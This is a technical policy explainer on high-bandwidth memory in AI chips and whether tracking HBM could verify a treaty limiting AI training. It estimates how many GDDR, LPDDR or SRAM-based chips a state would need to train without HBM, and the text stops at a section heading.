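# Training AI without high-bandwidth memory, and what that means for verifying an AI treaty

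## How tracking memory is meant to reveal hidden AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking thin memory chips and mounting the stack right beside a processor, so that data reaches the processor very quickly. Most of the leading processors for training large AI models contain HBM, and only three firms make it at a globally competitive scale. Several researchers have therefore proposed that, if countries ever sign an agreement limiting AI development, inspectors should track HBM as one way of finding AI chips that a government has not declared.

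Suppose such an agreement is in force. It bans training runs above a certain size, and inspectors at the memory factories follow every HBM stack to the server where it ends up. One government cheats by filling a building with processors that contain no HBM and read their data from the kind of memory used in gaming graphics cards or phones. The inspectors can account for every HBM stack, but the illegal cluster runs anyway. A memory check is any verification measure that finds AI chips by tracking HBM production or by looking for HBM in the hardware. How far anyone can trust one depends on whether the cheating government gets a useful cluster or a huge, expensive one that somebody soon notices.

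### How memory feeds a processor

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training multiplies the parameters with pieces of data, measures the error in the result, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. They are stored in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. When the processor needs some of them, the memory chip sends a block along data lines, wires that each carry one bit at a time, to SRAM, a small pool of much faster memory on the processor itself. Arithmetic units there do the multiplication, and the results travel back the same way. If the arithmetic units finish before the next block arrives, they sit idle. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares the chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt, so faster workers don't increase output if parts arrive late.

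Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read or write, equals the number of data lines times the speed of each line. GDDR, the memory on gaming and workstation graphics cards, uses a few very fast lines. Each chip has only 32, according to Wevolver's *High Bandwidth Memory* (2025), and at 28 gigabits per second per line, a typical speed for the current generation, it provides 112 gigabytes per second. HBM uses many more lines, each of them slower. A stack had 1,024 up to HBM3 and has 2,048 in HBM4, as Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* describes. A circuit board has no room for that many wires between two chips, so engineers place the stack millimeters from the processor and connect the two through an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Micron, one of the three HBM makers, lists over 2.8 terabytes per second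 for an HBM4 stack, about 25 times the bandwidth of the GDDR chip.

LPDDR is DRAM designed for phones and laptops. It is cheap per gigabyte and uses little power, but it is slower than HBM. SRAM is extremely fast, but a chip can hold very little of it, because every bit takes up area on the processor die that could have held arithmetic units.

| Memory | Where it sits | Typical bandwidth | Typical capacity | Who makes it |
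|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Stack beside the processor, in the same package | 0.5 TB/s (HBM3) to 2.8 TB/s (HBM4) per stack | 16 to 36 GB per stack | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron; China's CXMT is trying to catch up |
| GDDR | Separate chips on the circuit board | About 0.1 TB/s per chip | 2 to 3 GB per chip | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron |
| LPDDR | Separate packages on the board or on a small module | Under 0.1 TB/s per package | 16 to 32 GB per package | The same three, CXMT and smaller firms |
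| SRAM | Inside the processor die | Tens of TB/s on an ordinary die, thousands on a wafer-sized one | Usually under 1 GB; tens of GB on a wafer-sized chip | Whoever makes the processor |

A processor normally uses several memory chips at once. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* examined a processor from Nvidia's Hopper generation that had six HBM3 stacks of 16 GB each, with a combined bandwidth of over 3 TB/s. Capacity matters as well as speed. An engineer interviewed by Scientific American said that even with the best HBM, the memory close to a processor is one or two orders of magnitude smaller than large models need.

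### Measuring computing power

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

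US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step contains two operations, hence the 2. An H100 does 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

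A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would need about 117 H100s running at full speed to finish in 100 days. Real workloads reach only part of a chip's peak speed, and at 50 percent utilization the run would need about 234. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 234,000 to finish in the same time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so counting only operations, the smaller run would take roughly 700 to 2,300 ordinary PCs with decent graphics cards. This estimate ignores memory, as do H100-equivalents and TPP. A chip with no HBM can have a high TPP and still spend most of its time waiting for data.

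Processors are made on logic wafers, silicon discs on which a factory such as Taiwan's TSMC prints circuits before cutting each disc into dies. One wafer has room for roughly sixty dies the size of an H100's. Memory makers print DRAM on separate wafers in other factories. Tracking the HBM makers' output would miss an HBM-free accelerator (a chip that can train or run AI models without HBM), but making one still requires logic wafers.

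### Why HBM attracts verifiers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued for tracking AI chips rather than looking for secret data centers directly. AI chips come out of a narrow supply chain, whereas covert data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

HBM is one of the narrowest parts of that chain. The memory check rests on three facts given in *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer published in July 2026 by RAND, an American research organization. Most leading AI chips use HBM, only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale, and the difficult manufacturing steps take place in a handful of facilities in East Asia. The word "most" allows for some leading chips that don't use HBM. AI Frontiers makes the broader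 claim that every major AI chip maker uses HBM in its products, but those companies could also sell other chips without it.

The three companies are SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint, a market research firm, put their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50, 33 and 18 percent, as Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. AI Frontiers puts their combined share of HBM wafer output at 97 percent.

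Newcomers struggle mainly because of the stacking. The maker must cut tiny vertical channels through each DRAM die and fill them with metal to form connections called through-silicon vias, then bond 8, 12 or 16 dies on top of a base die without spoiling any of them. TrendForce, another market research firm, calls the yield of these connections a critical bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers. Yield is the share of output that works, and it falls with each added layer. If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks are good, but at 90 percent per layer only 28 percent are. Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, planned to start producing HBM3E (the generation before HBM4) at yields of 20 to 30 percent.

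The same three firms also dominate ordinary DRAM, so concentration alone doesn't set HBM apart. In the third quarter of 2026 they took 87 percent of all DRAM revenue, according to TrendForce figures in Park (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. HBM is useful to a verifier because it goes mostly into AI chips, whereas ordinary DRAM goes into phones, laptops and servers of every kind, so an inspector learns very little from a shipment of it. HBM also makes up only about a tenth of DRAM revenue, allowing for Micron. The investment bank Bernstein estimated HBM revenue in the same quarter at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, against $192.6 billion for all DRAM.

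Bernstein estimated HBM revenue from South Korea's export statistics by matching the regions where each firm makes or packages HBM with the value of exports from those regions (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to count HBM from outside the factories. The statistics also give destinations, and 22 percent of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. But they record value and weight, not the number of stacks, and Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's. An analyst converting revenue into stacks could therefore be far off. Inspectors inside the factories would count stacks much more accurately.

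### What the proposals contain

Tracking HBM is proposed as one part of a wider monitoring system. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor the whole production chain: HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors can't track a factory, production there would stop until they can. The notes to the article recommend starting with HBM production, logic dies and the later steps, along with key inputs such as the lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

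In the same notes, HBM is also a way to tell AI chips apart from other chips. Inspectors need one because the factories that make AI processors also make phone processors. Scher and colleagues write that current AI chips are recognizable by their large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits, "among other factors". They call this a snapshot and expect chip designs to change.

The draft agreement's notes to Article II explain that it measures chips in H100-equivalents because other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), matter less in training than the number of operations per second. That seems a sensible choice for a legal threshold, since a state can't escape it just by changing the memory. But if memory really is less important, a chip with plenty of operations per second and no HBM could still be worth building. The draft's definition of AI chips, which includes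 hardware repurposed for AI, would cover such a chip. A cluster of them above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be declared, but an inspector looking for HBM would miss it.

Other work builds on the same bottleneck. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) listed memory, along with operations per second and the connections between devices, as something verifiers can measure. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking new chips through the three HBM makers, TSMC and ASML, and expect this to be sufficient today. They are less hopeful about finding existing chips, since satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts. They consider only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate a treaty. The cheating government in the opening example would use this gap.

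### The objection to a single checkpoint

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, puts the opposing view bluntly, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The article is about US export controls, and only some of its reasoning applies to treaty inspections. Smuggling through third countries is much harder when inspectors are in the factory. The article's point about software applies better to a treaty. It credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's competitive, cheap model partly to better memory management. If programmers can make training less dependent on fast memory, counting that memory becomes less useful, and inspectors can't prevent that.

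The usual reply is that a check only has to make cheating slower, more expensive and easier to notice. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates an evader who trains a model over the internet on thousands of small, unregistered groups of chips. In the simulation, adding a limit on the total memory of an unregistered group nearly doubled the evader's cost and required five times as many groups. These figures extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. Doubling the cost would probably not deter a government that badly wanted the model. The fivefold rise in sites seems to me more important, because every site needs equipment, electricity and visits from technicians, any of whom might talk.

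Chatham House itself recommends several layers of control because evading all of them is much harder than evading one or two. Article VI already has layers, so the two positions are closer than the quotation suggests. The objection is serious when someone uses the memory check by itself, for example to certify that a country has no undeclared AI chips because all the HBM is accounted for.

### Three conditions

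Such a certificate would be sound only under three conditions:

- Training needs HBM.
- Inspectors can count the HBM.
- Nothing else substitutes for it.

Training is said to need HBM because a large run must move so much data that processors with slower memory would idle most of the time. Current practice fits this claim. TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Memory Technology Review* (2026) describes an industry that uses HBM for training, GDDR and LPDDR for running finished models and for small devices, and standard DDR as the general working memory of computers. But these are the choices of buyers who are free to buy HBM, so they are weak evidence about what a government could manage if it had a strong reason to avoid HBM.

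HBM is already getting harder to count. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, but that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Inspectors who started counting HBM now as it left the factory would miss any of those stacks still in storage.

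The value of tracking HBM depends on how many extra chips a government would need to train AI without it. The government could buy more processors with GDDR or LPDDR, each of which would idle for longer, or use chips that keep everything in SRAM. If matching an HBM cluster this way takes 20% more chips, tracking memory is nearly worthless against a determined state. If it takes twenty times as many, the state has to hide far larger purchases of logic wafers and far higher electricity use, which helps inspectors a great deal even if they never find any HBM.

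## Working out how much memory a training run needs

The number of extra chips a government would need depends on how much data the chips must hold during training (capacity) and how fast that data must move (bandwidth). A cluster can have plenty of one and far too little of the other. A thousand office PCs hold a lot of data but move it slowly, while a chip full of SRAM moves data quickly but holds little.

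### Capacity

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Each step has a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, and a backward pass, in which they return through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe what a chip keeps in HBM while it does this:

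- weights, which are most of the parameters themselves
- gradients, one number per parameter giving the direction and size of the correction
- optimizer state, running averages of past gradients that smooth out the corrections
- activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the chip needs again on the way back

Weights, gradients and optimizer state grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so one formula covers them:

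Minimum number of chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory per chip

*MegaTrain* (2026), which describes how to train very large models on a single GPU (a graphics processor, such as the H100), puts the minimum memory at 12 bytes per parameter. The weight and the gradient take 2 bytes each as 16-bit numbers, and the popular Adam optimizer keeps two 32-bit averages, which take 8. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, because adding a tiny correction to a 16-bit number can leave it unchanged. This copy brings the total to 16 bytes. Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Intelligence*, a study from Intel and Georgia Tech, assume 20 bytes because they also add up gradients in 32 bits.

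A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bytes each needs 16 TB of memory, not counting activations. That would fill 200 chips with 80 GB each, like the H100. It would also fill 500 chips with 32 GB each, about the most that a gaming card has, or 32,000 chips with 0.5 GB of SRAM each.

| Memory per chip | 12 bytes per parameter | 16 bytes | 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 150 chips | 200 chips | 250 chips |
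| 32 GB | 375 | 500 | 625 |
| 0.5 GB | 24,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |

These minimums stay the same however long the run takes. A government willing to wait ten times as long needs only a tenth of the FLOP/s, but it still needs enough memory to hold the model.

Real runs use many more chips than the minimum needed to hold the model in memory. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes each it would fit on 35 H100s. But Nvidia needed 256 H100s to get the best speed per chip when it trained the model for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Nvidia needed fewer of its newer Blackwell chips, which it attributes to their faster arithmetic and larger, faster HBM.

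Activations also take up memory, and how much depends on how much text the chips process at once. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's design, so Tithi and colleagues use outside estimates of 1.8 trillion parameters and 120 layers, each of which passes on 10,752 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, storing only what passes between the layers takes about 2.6 MB per token, or 85 GB for a single passage of 32,768 tokens. Their full batch of 1,024 such passages would take 87 TB, more than twice the 36 TB for everything else. Developers avoid storing all of this at once by splitting the batch into small pieces, finishing each before starting the next, and adding up the gradients.

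Developers have two other ways to save memory. One is recomputation, in which the chip saves the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Tithi and colleagues put the extra time for recomputing everything at 30 percent. *TokenJoule* (2026) models the energy needed to train Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, on 64 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. It estimates that doubling each chip's memory would cut that energy by 28 percent, because the chips could stop recomputing and would have to split fewer layers among themselves. Developers would have to rearrange the run to use the extra memory. Otherwise, no hardware upgrade it considers saves more than 6 percent.

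The other way is to move data out to slower, cheaper memory, which programmers call offloading. Optimizer state suits this well because it makes up 8 of the 12 bytes and the chip uses it only once per step. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step took 19.9 seconds, and that updating the parameters took only 0.29 seconds of that. If a chip kept 40 GB of optimizer state in ordinary server memory, behind a link that carries 50 GB per second, fetching the data and sending it back would take 1.6 seconds, or 8 percent of such a step.

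Activations are harder to move because the chip produces them quickly and needs them back within the same step. *SlackSwap* (2026) simulated moving them for BERT-Large, a small older language model, on an A100. The model saved 13.9 GB of activations in a step lasting 173 milliseconds, and only 11 percent of them could be moved out of the GPU's memory and back without delaying the arithmetic.

MegaTrain is an extreme case of offloading. A model with 100 billion parameters needs at least 1.2 TB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, far more than any GPU's own memory, so nearly all of it has to sit outside the GPU. Offloading doesn't speed up the GPU's arithmetic, though, and one H100 at 50 percent utilization would need 64 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A shortage of memory capacity is therefore mostly a nuisance that developers can work around on chips with tens of gigabytes, but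 it is much more serious on chips with half a gigabyte.

### Bandwidth and the roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation does for each byte it moves to or from memory. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) writes it as I = F/B, where F is the number of FLOP and B the number of bytes. The roofline rule then gives the fastest speed a chip can reach:

Attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

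On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises straight until it reaches the chip's peak speed and then goes flat, like one side of a roof. The corner is at peak speed divided by bandwidth. For an H100, *MLSYSIM* (2026) divides 989 TFLOP/s by 3.35 TB/s and gets about 295 FLOP per byte. A calculation above that intensity is compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic units limit its speed, and one below it is memory-bound, meaning bandwidth does. At 30 FLOP per byte, an H100 reaches about 100 TFLOP/s, a tenth of its peak.

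Slow memory doesn't necessarily leave arithmetic units idle, because what matters is the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. *RATrain* (2026) trains language models on the MT-3000, a Chinese supercomputer processor that uses ordinary DDR memory. Each of its clusters of cores reaches 8.1 TFLOP/s and gets only about 30 GB/s from memory, less than a hundredth of the H100's bandwidth. That is 270 FLOP per byte, slightly better than the H100's ratio. Each cluster's arithmetic is slow too, so matching one H100's peak would take about 122 of them. RATrain also has to work around a limit of 20 GB per cluster and links between clusters that carry just 3.7 GB/s.

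Some sources give the H100's corner as 590 instead of 295 because they count operations on 8-bit numbers, which the chip does twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number also takes half the space, so the calculation's intensity doubles too, and memory limits the H100 about as often as before.

### Why pretraining reuses data and text generation doesn't

Most of the arithmetic in a language model multiplies large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Take a square matrix of weights with n rows and n columns, and multiply it by the activations of m tokens, with n numbers for each token. This takes 2n²m FLOP. With 2-byte numbers, the chip reads 2n² bytes of weights and 2nm bytes of activations, and writes 2nm bytes of results. So

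I = 2n²m ÷ (2n² + 4nm) = nm ÷ (n + 2m).

The table sets n to 10,000, close to the estimate for GPT-4, and varies the number of tokens the chip processes together.

| Tokens together (m) | FLOP per byte | Fastest speed on an H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.35 TFLOP/s | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 107 TFLOP/s | 11% |
| 250 | 238 | 798 TFLOP/s | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1,430 | 989 TFLOP/s | 100% |

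In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight thousands of times after reading it once. Actual reuse is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that one matrix can stay in the processor's SRAM while the other is streamed in. When neither fits, the chip has to read some blocks again.

A model that generates text has to finish one token before it can start the next, so for a single user, each weight loaded from memory is used for only one multiplication and one addition. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a shift from multiplying a matrix by a matrix to multiplying a matrix by a vector, which makes memory the main bottleneck. In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), raising the processor's clock speed above about 400 MHz did not speed up generation. It did speed up the reading of the user's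 prompt, which resembles pretraining because the whole prompt is available from the start.

Serving many users at once helps because they all share the weights, but each conversation also needs its own key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens that the chip rereads for every new one. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the cache takes 516 KB per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek compressed V3's cache to 70 KB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 52 GB for Llama and 7 GB for V3, and an H100 would take about 15 milliseconds to read the 52 GB once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave the H200 the same computing speed as the H100 but much faster memory, to improve generation rather than peak performance.

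Two features of newer models complicate this division. Mixture-of-experts models divide part of each layer into many blocks called experts and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. The chips must store all 671 billion, so the memory capacity needed grows much faster than the arithmetic. Each expert also sees fewer tokens, so the same arithmetic needs more memory bandwidth. If a model has 16 experts and uses two per token, a batch of 2,000 tokens gives each expert about 250, and in the table above that pushes the intensity below the H100's 295. Developers can raise the intensity again by sending each expert tokens from many chips, but this puts more load on the interconnect.

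In pretraining, longer contexts (the amount of text a model takes into account at once) make attention less dependent on memory bandwidth. Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with the others, and its arithmetic grows with the square of the context length, while the data it reads grows only in proportion to the length. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), about training on AMD's MI300X chips, found that HBM bandwidth usually limits attention until texts reach 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is longer than many practitioners expect. In generation, a longer context has the opposite effect because the model has a bigger cache to reread.

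### Measurements with faster and slower memory

The roofline rule suggests that pretraining should tolerate fairly slow memory, but direct measurements are scarce. The ideal experiment would pretrain a large model on thousands of chips and change only the memory speed, and nobody seems to have published one. Zhao and colleagues report that training DeepSeek's V3 reached about 44 percent of the chips' peak computing speed, but every chip had the same memory, so the figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from memory. Some of the loss certainly had another cause, because chips spent about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second step waiting for other chips.

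The closest thing to a direct test is *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a computing center at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. It compares the H100, with 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, to the H200, with 4.8 TB/s. Both have a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The researchers pretrained Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on four GPUs of each kind. At the full 700 watts, the H200s processed 34,107 tokens per second and the H100s 30,271, so doubling the bandwidth increased speed by 13 percent. At a 400-watt limit, the H100s were faster, processing 24,853 tokens per second to the H200s' 22,286.

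The comparison is imperfect because the H200 also has 50 percent more memory, and because the researchers used the largest batch that ran stably on each chip, so the batch sizes may have differed. The paper labels the speeds as per GPU, but training Llama 3 8B takes roughly 48 billion FLOP per token, so one H100 would have to run well above its peak to reach the reported speed. The figures are more likely totals for four GPUs, which would mean the H100s ran at about 37 percent of peak. The ratio between the two chips is the same either way.

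Doubling the bandwidth cut the time per token by 11 percent, so the H100s probably spent around 22 percent of their time on memory-bound work. At half the bandwidth, that work would take twice as long, so training would take at least 22 percent longer. At a quarter of the bandwidth, training would take at least 67 percent longer. These are lower bounds because some matrix multiplications that are not quite memory-bound at 2.4 TB/s would become so at 0.6 TB/s.

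*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) studies how to save energy by changing the memory and processor clocks separately for the operations in a training step. The researchers used an RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming card with GDDR memory, and a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Nine of the 21 matrix multiplications ran 2 to 3 percent faster with the memory at about half its usual clock. Part of that gain is probably noise, since the researchers' best settings did slightly worse when they repeated the measurements. Smaller operations depended heavily on memory. One that adds two sets of numbers lost only 0.6 percent of its speed when the processor clock fell from its maximum of 2,100 MHz to 840 MHz, so the processor must have been waiting for data most of the time. When the researchers applied a single setting to a whole forward or backward pass, low memory clocks always slowed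 it down, because the small operations lost more time than the big multiplications gained. The model was tiny, though, and the card had only 12 GB, so the researchers measured one layer and scaled up the result.

The effect of memory bandwidth on training large models has only been simulated. Tithi and colleagues modeled training on 8,192 future GPUs, each about 4.6 times as fast as an H100, and raised the HBM bandwidth from 3 to 48 TB/s. With 16 times the bandwidth, the 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained 4.5 times as fast, a similar model with 29 trillion parameters trained 3.2 times as fast, and GPT-3, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, trained 2.6 times as fast. Cutting bandwidth to a sixteenth would therefore slow training by a factor of only about 2.6 to 4.5, which is encouraging for a government without HBM.

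The model's predictions come within 10 percent of real runs on the systems its makers tested, but the GPUs in this experiment don't exist yet. The simulation also searches thousands of ways to divide the work and picks the best one. Among the 5,000 best arrangements on an ordinary network, the worst was up to 80 percent slower than the best, and a secret project with unusual hardware might not find a good arrangement quickly.

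*SPAD* (2025) estimates that a chip that only reads prompts takes 32 percent longer when its memory bandwidth is cut to 1.5 TB/s. Reading prompts is similar to the forward half of pretraining. The paper still proposes GDDR instead of HBM for this chip because GDDR is cheaper.

### Reinforcement learning needs fast generation

Pretraining is no longer the whole of training. In reinforcement learning, a later phase, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a math problem, and training then reinforces the attempts that scored well. Each round has three parts:

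- The model writes a large number of attempts, one token at a time.
- A program or another model grades them.
- The chips update the parameters with a forward and a backward pass, much as in pretraining.

Writing the attempts is ordinary text generation, and so is most of the grading when a model does it. Patel and colleagues note that a program can check code, but a model has to judge legal or creative writing, which adds more generation. They expect training as a whole to become more like inference (running a finished model). Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

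A project's FLOP count understates the hardware it needs. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining with that many FLOP in 100 days takes about 23 H100s at 50 percent utilization. If the project instead spent all 10^23 FLOP on generating text, with each chip working on 32 texts at a time, the roofline rule would cap each H100 at 107 TFLOP/s, and the project would need about 110 of them to finish in the same 100 days. Larger batches would lower that number, and long key-value caches would raise it.

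This makes reinforcement learning the phase that a lack of HBM hurts most, unless a government has chips with a lot of SRAM, which has even higher bandwidth. It also makes "training hardware" a poor category for a treaty, because a data center that a government declares as serving chatbots contains the hardware that reinforcement learning needs.

Limits in FLOP/s have a similar weakness, as Nvidia's H20 shows. According to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), the chip, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but at least comparable memory bandwidth. In 8-bit arithmetic its roofline corner is at 74 FLOP per byte, against 590 for the H100. Generating text at realistic batch sizes takes fewer than 74 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of both chips. A hundred H20s can therefore generate text about as fast as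 a hundred H100s, yet they count as only 15 H100-equivalents, just under the 16 at which the draft treaty requires a declaration. Because the H20 contains HBM, a memory check would catch this case even though a FLOP/s limit would not.

### Two reference runs

The two 100-day runs used earlier to count H100s, of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, also make it easier to compare kinds of hardware.

The smaller run is at the prohibition threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues set the threshold slightly below the 3×10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They count 50 to 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. A run of this size is the smallest that would break the strict version of a treaty, and the hardest to find.

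According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two other proposals set the threshold for prohibition at 10^27 FLOP: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. They also cap cluster speed, at 10^19 FLOP/s and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs 1.16×10^20 useful FLOP/s, so it would exceed both speed limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals with lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, though some of these trigger regulation rather than a ban.

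The larger run is probably close to what leading developers do today, though they rarely publish the figures. Tithi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that comes to roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, and the compute used for AI has since grown four- to fivefold a year, according to the paper on kernel-level DVFS. If the largest single runs also grew fourfold a year, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but they may have grown more slowly than the total.

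Memory capacity matters much more for the smaller run. A 10^24 FLOP run needs about 234 H100s for the arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, and a trillion-parameter model needs 200 just to fit. The 234,000 H100s for the larger run could hold more than a thousand copies of the same model. A government using chips with 0.5 GB of SRAM would need at least 32,000 of them for either run, and in the smaller run most of them would be there only to store the model.

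## Judging gaming and workstation graphics cards with GDDR memory

Graphics cards with GDDR memory are the easiest HBM-free hardware for a government to get, because shops worldwide sell them to gamers, animators and engineers. Nvidia makes the most powerful ones. Its RTX 5090 gaming card went on sale in January 2025, and its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card has three times as much memory. AMD also sells graphics cards with GDDR6, and the start-up Tenstorrent builds AI accelerators with it, but researchers have published far more about training on Nvidia's cards.

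The table compares the two cards with the H100 and H200, which use HBM. Most of the figures come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which took them from Nvidia's documents. The H100's price comes from *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), and the RTX 5090's launch price comes from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | H200 |
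|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | GDDR7 | GDDR7 | HBM | HBM |
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 210 | 504 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 419 | 1,008 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 32 | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Power (W) | 575 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Link to other cards, both directions (GB/s) | 128 | 128 | 900 | 900 |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | $1.89 per hour to rent | about $30,000 | $4.00 per hour to rent |
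| Bytes of bandwidth per 1,000 FLOP (16-bit) | 8.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Watts per TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

HBM chips have improved since the H200. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, has about 280 GB of memory, according to an interview in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026).

### Speed and bandwidth

The RTX PRO 6000 has slightly more memory bandwidth per FLOP than the H100, and the RTX 5090 has two and a half times as much as the H100. By the roofline rule, the RTX 5090 can reach its peak speed on any calculation above about 117 FLOP per byte, while the H100 needs about 295. So memory limits the RTX 5090 less often than the H100, but only because its arithmetic is slower. A government would need about five RTX 5090s, or two RTX PRO 6000s, to match the peak speed of one H100.

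Part of that slowness is deliberate. Multiplying two matrices means adding up thousands of products, and training programs usually keep the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. Nvidia limits the RTX 5090 to half its real speed when it uses a 32-bit total. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 TFLOP/s with a 32-bit total and 419 TFLOP/s with a 16-bit one. The draft treaty would require a declaration at 16 H100-equivalents, which is 76 RTX 5090s by the lower figure and 38 by the higher one.

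These cards compare even better with HBM chips at generating text, where memory bandwidth usually sets the speed. Two RTX 5090s together have slightly more bandwidth than an H100, so the generation in reinforcement learning might need only about two gaming cards per H100 instead of five. But the cards' memory has to hold the model, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, would fill 21 RTX 5090s before counting any key-value cache. The cards would also have to pass results to one another for every new token.

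### Capacity, links, power and reliability

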